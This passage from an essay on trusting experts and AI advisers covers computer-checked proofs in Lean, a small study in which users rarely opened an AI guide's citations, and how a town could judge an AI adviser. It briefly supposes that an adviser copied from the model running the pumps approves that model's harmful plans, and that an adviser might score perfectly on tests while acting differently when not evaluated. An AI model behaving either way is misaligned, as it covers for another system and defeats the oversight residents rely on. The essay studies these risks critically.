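In mathematics, a better option is to have computers check proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If one mathematician needed two weeks to check each manuscript by hand, checking all 722 would take almost 28 years.

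To accept a proof in Lean, readers need to trust the checking program, but not the model that found the proof or a referee who followed it. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem, which still takes a mathematician but is usually far less work than following the proof. If nobody has formalised a result, readers have to follow the argument themselves or trust someone who has followed it.

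Few questions that affect people's lives allow such proofs. A computer might verify that the aquifer will stay above its limit if yearly rainfall is at least 300 millimetres and the rock carries water as the model assumes, but it can't prove that either assumption is true. The proof would still help, because the hydrologist could examine the two assumptions instead of the pumping strategy. No comparable proof would show whether a chatbot's advice about a marriage was good for the couple.

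### AI systems as the trusted expert

If human experts fall behind, people may turn to an AI adviser. It might explain the pumping plan to anyone at any hour and cite a source for each claim. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, built such a guide to AI legislation, with links from every answer to the passages behind it. They tested it on 24 people who knew little about two AI bills. Participants took the citations as a sign that the answers were well grounded but rarely opened them to check. They could also view a bill from a perspective such as a policymaker's or a civilian's, and these perspectives and the system's suggested questions influenced what they explored.

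The study is small. Not checking citations may also be sensible when other people check them. If 1,000 residents read the same answer and each has a 1% chance of checking a false citation in it, somebody will almost certainly discover the error. But if the adviser writes a different answer for each resident, a false citation has only a 1% chance of being discovered. Residents would then trust the citations partly because they assume that other people have checked them, when nobody else has.

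A more basic problem is how residents could know that the adviser deserves their trust. They might ask another AI system to evaluate it, but then they need a reason to trust the evaluator. If the adviser and the evaluator are both copies of the model that runs the pumps, the adviser may approve that model's harmful plans as often as its good ones. By Goldman's condition, its approval would then give residents no further evidence that a plan is good. An adviser from another developer would help only to the extent that it made different errors, and developers who train on similar data may produce systems that make similar errors.

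The town can break the circle with evidence that people can check for themselves. In one respect this is easier with an AI adviser than with a human one, because the town could ask it about 10,000 past decisions in an afternoon and compare its answers with what happened. The test would work only if the adviser hadn't seen those results during training, and the town would have to repeat it whenever the developer updated the adviser. Even a perfect score couldn't distinguish an honest adviser from the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe. The record would also justify much more trust on questions like those in the test, such as pressure and short-term supply, than on the questions where residents most need advice.

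An AI adviser also has no fee to lose and no licence for the town to revoke, so the town would have to hold its developer liable for bad advice. The developer would face the same calculation as the consultant who skipped the test, but it could give the same bad advice to a thousand towns before any of them found out.
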